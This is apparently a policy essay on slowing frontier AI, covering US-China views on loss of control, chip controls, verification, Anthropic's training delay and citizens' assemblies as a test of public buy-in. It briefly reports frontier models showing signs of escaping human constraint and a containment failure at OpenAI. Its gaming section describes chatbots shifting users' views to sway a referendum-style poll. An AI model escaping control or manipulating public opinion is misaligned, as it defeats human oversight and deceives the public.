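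### What China says about losing control

Official Chinese writing now describes the danger much as Western campaigners do. 青原 (2026) warned in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("how to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), added that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

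The essay does not call for a slowdown. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary published on the journal's website in July after the Hugging Face attack, described loss of control as a real risk but said that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up to the November essay, called for safety red lines and AI that always stays under human control. It proposed that countries build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Frontier training is among the most sensitive subjects, so cooperation on it would come late under that plan.

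China also names loss of control among AI's risks in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the framework warns of AI's "self-accelerating" trend. Yet some Chinese companies are pursuing that acceleration. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

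These texts suggest that the Chinese government recognises how harmful losing control would be but has not decided that the danger justifies stopping. A bargain is therefore possible, but a government that hoped its rival would slow down first would say the same things.

### How far behind China is, and what chip controls do

Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese writers see that lead shrinking. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, points to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. The model ranked fourth overall among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so they may understate the American lead if US companies are holding back stronger ones.

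The United States tries to preserve its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, but Chinese companies had partly avoided those restrictions by renting computing power abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access completely.

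Chip controls weaken the race argument, because a country whose rival is short of chips can slow down for longer without falling behind. They may also make an agreement less likely. The November essay in *Qiushi* argued that unilateral export controls were destroying trust between the major powers and making it hard to cooperate even on joint risk assessments. Amodei wants Washington to negotiate on safety while keeping the controls in place.

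Neither chip controls nor a moratorium can take back the models that Chinese companies have already released. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish their leading models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own machines.

### Whether each side could check the other

When *C* is 5 in the game above, the outcome depends on whether each state believes that the other has paused. Trump and Xi Jinping have taken first steps. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On November 20, the day after they met in Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

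An incident hotline does not let either country check the other's training runs. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that the two governments should start with monitoring and responding to incidents, and should agree on red lines for loss of control and misuse. He also warned that other countries would have little reason to slow down if either one refused to be bound.

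Anthropic accepts that a global pause would need all the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company suggested agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The 1987 treaty on those weapons worked for years because inspectors could count each side's missiles and watch them being destroyed. It ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile.

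Very large training runs are visible in some of the same ways, since they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Research is much easier to hide. A data centre that serves customers looks the same from outside as one that runs automated experiments, and a better training method can fit in a short file. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records, which neither government has announced it would give the other. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said the world still lacks the tools to pace development across the whole industry.

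Some Chinese observers also doubt Anthropic's motives. A paper from Fudan University agrees that any pause would need both the United States and China, but describes the company's proposal as part of an effort to strengthen its market position. If officials in Beijing share that view, they will be slow to take an American company's restraint as a sign of good faith.

### What one company achieved alone

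Anthropic has tried a small slowdown on its own. On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

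Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses little progress towards automating AI research.

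The estimate depends on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, which nobody has been able to test against a full cycle. The same forecasters now expect AI to outperform human AI researchers at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If AI speeds up its own development less than they think, a late start to training might matter more. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned whether the delay was a sacrifice at all, asking if Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time refining those models anyway.

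Waiting periods seem to achieve more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Effect in the forecasters' model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
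| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

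A delay of about four months would fit within an American lead of 6 to 12 months, so the race argument is a poor objection to a waiting period that binds every American company. It is a much better objection to the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably need China's agreement. He would pause AI research now to gain time and to show Beijing that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

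## Ways to give public judgement a set role in policy

Someone must have the authority to start a pause that lasts for years and to decide when it ends. The public influences such decisions only indirectly, through elections and what politicians and executives think voters will do. A government that wants public judgement to count more predictably has five main options.

| Instrument | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | How it fails |
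|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll used as advice | Quick answers from a sample | Officials, who may ignore it | A percentage | Wording changes the result, and few respondents know the subject |
| Referendum | The votes of everyone who turns out | Voters | A yes or no | Money dominates the campaign, and one question leaves no room for conditions |
| Ordinary legislation | Elections, lobbying and expert testimony | Legislators | A binding law | Bills stall or follow organised interests |
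| Citizens' assembly or deliberative poll | Evidence and discussion among people drawn by lot | Members advise, officials decide | Recommendations, or opinions before and after discussion | Organisers slant the evidence, or officials shelve the result |
| Regulator with a risk limit | A limit set by elected bodies, and estimates of the risk | The regulator | Permission, conditions or refusal | Nobody can estimate the risk well |

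Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, says polls give only a broad indication of how people might judge a proposal. Even so, in Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 80% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans said that when Congress is about to vote on a law, it is very or extremely important for news outlets to report whether most Americans support it.

Referendums reach far more people than assemblies do, but most voters have little time to study the question. Small groups such as assemblies can have well-informed discussions, but they are less representative and reach fewer people (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The United States has no national referendum, so Americans have voted directly on AI only through state and local measures such as those on data centres.

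The instruments also suit different tasks. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept and at judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. Assemblies are too slow and lack the expertise to work out why an AI system has malfunctioned. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could agree in advance on what those officials may do.

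These instruments could therefore be combined. An assembly could advise on an acceptable level of risk, a legislature could write it into law, and a regulator could apply it, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Choosing the assembly's members by lot also matters, because people in senior positions have somewhat different priorities from everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others.

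### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

The best-known case of ordinary residents ruling on a frightening new technology concerned recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Biologists themselves had warned of the risks, and in 1974 many of them agreed to postpone some of the more hazardous experiments. The next year, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, discussed the conditions under which the work could continue. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, then wrote guidelines that ranked laboratories by containment, from P1 (the least) to P4 (the most).

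Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge. The plan went through thinly attended meetings until June 8, 1976, when a local newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years, called a public hearing. In a press release, he warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The hearing took place on June 23, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

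In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three more. Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time by a group of left-wing scientists, says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The council also asked for a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find any who were undecided. He appointed residents instead, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious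 disease doctor.

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. The members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research continue under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

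The council debated the recommendations in February. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight members in approving the board's plan. The new law prohibited P4 work and set up a five-member committee to oversee experiments. The Harvard Crimson found that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both admired the board's work.

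David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city's rules forbade experiments the NIH allowed, and the rules forced some Harvard biologists to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. A 1978 ordinance accidentally repealed the rules, and by the following year the oversight committee had lost too many members to function.

The biotechnology firm Biogen helped to revive the rules when it wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980. It worked with the city on a new ordinance and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected only to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then shut down an expensive plant at any time. Biogen noted in an internal document that in Cambridge the battle had already "been fought", while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. Residents objected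 to its plans, the city considered a ban, and the firm eventually settled in Cambridge. Both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules were at most part of the reason they chose Cambridge.

### What carries over to AI

The Cambridge case shows that a board without research scientists can reach a decision that both sides respect, given a narrow question, the power to request information and about 100 hours. Sullivan's reason for leaving scientists off the board also applies to superintelligence, on which the experts are just as divided. The board's advice had consequences because the council already had the legal power to act on it. Biogen wanted rules it could rely on before it built a plant, and an AI company planning a data centre has a similar reason to want them.

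Other features of the case do not transfer to AI. The board could build on NIH guidelines that already matched types of experiment to levels of containment. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the enclosure around OpenAI's models failed in July 2026. Cambridge could also regulate research only within its own borders. Councillor Barbara Ackermann said that if scientists could not do the research in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. This is a local version of the race argument, which is more serious when an accident elsewhere could kill people everywhere.

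The board also declined to consider the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering. Any decision about whether to build superintelligence has to consider such issues, because people may not want it even if it is safe. The research the board approved also caused far less trouble than people had feared, so the case cannot show whether such a board would stop something truly dangerous.

### Deliberative exercises on AI

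In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) credits the method to the political scientist James Fishkin and says that average opinions often change substantially.

In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. They voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish them, and the government complied. At the start, only 37% had been in favour and more than a third were undecided. But among people who took a side, the share in favour rose only from 57% to 59%, according to figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). Discussion mainly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they divided in much the same way as those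 who had already taken a side.

Taiwan has the clearest example of a deliberation on AI that preceded a law. In 2024, fraudsters were using AI to impersonate well-known people in advertisements. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the website of former digital minister Audrey Tang, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 of them to match the population. They met online in 44 groups. About 85% agreed on measures that included making platforms liable for losses, and a law later passed with support from several parties.

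That agreement existed before the deliberation. A Japanese-language note, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, quotes digital ministry figures showing that 85.5% supported large fines for platforms that misused AI after the discussion, down 4.4 points from before it. The assembly probably helped by turning a popular demand into specific proposals. Its members were also volunteers, and a lottery that balances age and region cannot make their level of concern typical of the public.

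Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran two exercises in late 2025. Its report *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the first, in October, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. The law covers algorithms that make predictions about people, not generative AI. Control groups of 273 and 67 people did not deliberate, so researchers could separate the effect of discussion from that of changes in the news.

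In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, at a forum that six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organise. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials. Participants were wary of agents handling medical or financial tasks, but became more open to them if users had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises these findings but names no product that Meta changed because of them.

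A Swiss assembly the same month came closer to the question of control by calling for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions autonomously. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that the organisers, a technical university and its partners, also surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The assembly's 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, but only the government could create one.

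None of these exercises asked a random sample of the public whether anyone should build superintelligence. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly on the speed of frontier development. Landemore and Tang think the United States and China would each prefer a shared slowdown but do not trust the other to keep to it. They want a witness independent of both companies and states, because evaluators hired by the laboratories could not reassure a rival government.

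### A test for public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep a prohibition in place until there was "strong public buy-in", but it does not specify how to measure this. One measure comes from the Future of Life Institute's own polling, which classed people as "not bought in" if they thought a technology should never be developed, or should be developed only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. A majority were not bought in on expert-level AI, and just under one in ten were bought in.

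That measure would not work as a test for lifting the ban. Someone who wants proof of safety first might well agree once scientists had supplied it, so the question has to come after the scientific finding. One version for the United States could work like this:

- **Trigger.** Congress bans superintelligence and sets a maximum acceptable risk. The test begins only when an independent regulator finds that a proposed system would stay below it.
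- **Assembly.** The Census Bureau draws 500 adults by lot. They hear witnesses chosen in equal numbers by supporters and opponents, write a two-page summary of the arguments, and vote.
- **Population and question.** The bureau sends the summary to a separate probability sample of 4,000 adults. It asks whether the law should allow companies to build AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, under the stated conditions, or continue to forbid it. People may say they are unsure, and half see the options in reverse order.
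- **Majority.** The assembly must vote in favour, and at least 62% of the sample must choose "allow". Unsure answers count as not agreeing.
- **Timing.** A new sample must reach 62% again six months later. A failed test rules out another for two years.
- **Certification.** Statisticians nominated by both parties check the sampling and publish the anonymous data. Congress must then vote on lifting the ban within 60 days.

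The 62% is a threshold of 60% plus a margin of error of about 2 points, which assumes a sample of 4,000 and a design effect of 1.8, similar to AP-NORC's. The choice of 60% is a judgement. A bare majority seems too little for a decision that may be irreversible, while requiring 90% would give a small minority a veto.

The limit on repeat tests is important because repeated polling makes a chance majority much more likely. Suppose the law required only a simple majority in one poll of 1,000 people, and true support was 48%. With the same design effect, a poll would show a majority by chance about 17% of the time. A government that polled every three months for two years would have a 78% chance of getting at least one majority.

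People on opposing sides of a policy could draft the question together. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports a small precedent, in which the AI Policy Institute and an economist who opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill jointly surveyed 1,018 likely voters.

### How to game it

A company could avoid the test by building a system that fell just short of the definition. The regulator would need its own measure of capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about whether perplexity is a good one.

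Companies could also try to change people's minds with their own products. *DeliberationBench* reports an experiment with 4,088 people in which chatbots shifted their views on policy. In the persuasion study described earlier, AI shifted opinion by 12.9 points at first, but the effect was only 1.9 points months later. If true support were 50%, the initial shift would raise it to about 63%, enough to pass the first survey. By the second survey, it might have fallen back to 52%. The six-month gap therefore protects against a single campaign, but not against an assistant that keeps raising the subject with hundreds of millions of users. The law would have to forbid that and let auditors check for it.

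A friendly process can also produce agreement. *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites a study of AI-assisted group discussion in which more than 80% of participants felt more heard and came away with "more buy-in" than after an ordinary online chat. Feeling heard has value, but it isn't evidence that the system is safe.

Governments could try to sway the survey by timing it to follow good news or by pairing it with a cash payment to every adult. People who want a permanent ban could obstruct the process, for example by refusing to nominate witnesses or statisticians, but a court could fill the empty places after a deadline. However the law is drafted, a later Congress could repeal the whole arrangement, so its strength would depend on how much repeal would hurt politicians at the next election.

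### Objections

An assembly's organiser chooses the witnesses, the briefing and the question, and can steer the result without lying. Outside checks like Stanford's help, but companies that pay for a forum still influence its subject. Participants in the November forum discussed how agents should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones. Letting both sides choose witnesses is a better safeguard, and a government could go further by having two organisers run separate assemblies. If the assemblies reached opposite conclusions, the government would know not to rely on either.

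Deliberation is also slow. The test above would take about a year, and if superintelligence would cure diseases, many people could die because of the delay. But much of the work could overlap with the regulator's safety review, and Cambridge took only about seven months to go from moratorium to law.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes saving time by starting with a worldwide consultation through AI companies' chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Slower assemblies would then revise it. She acknowledges that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the people whose views they would summarise, and that a few laboratories would control the models.

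Simulating the public does not work yet, though it would be even faster. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built AI agents from the records of real survey respondents and had them debate South Korea's reactors. The agents did not reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

Officials can ignore an assembly's advice. The 150 members of France's 2019–20 climate convention produced 149 proposals. An advocate of such assemblies claims in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that more than 60% are now policy, but in 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10. Landemore expects a global AI constitution to carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Moral weight alone would be too weak to stop a company on the verge of superintelligence. A law that obliges Congress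 to vote by a fixed date is stronger, though Congress could still vote against the public.

An American test would also leave out most of the people at risk. Patel and Wilson (2025) argue for a global assembly in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* The European Union's panels, in which about 2,000 randomly selected citizens have taken part, show that assemblies can work across borders and languages, but the governments involved had agreed to hold them. A global assembly would need China to let its citizens hear criticism of official policy and respond freely. Until it does, the most practical course is for each willing country to run its own test and bring the results to negotiations.
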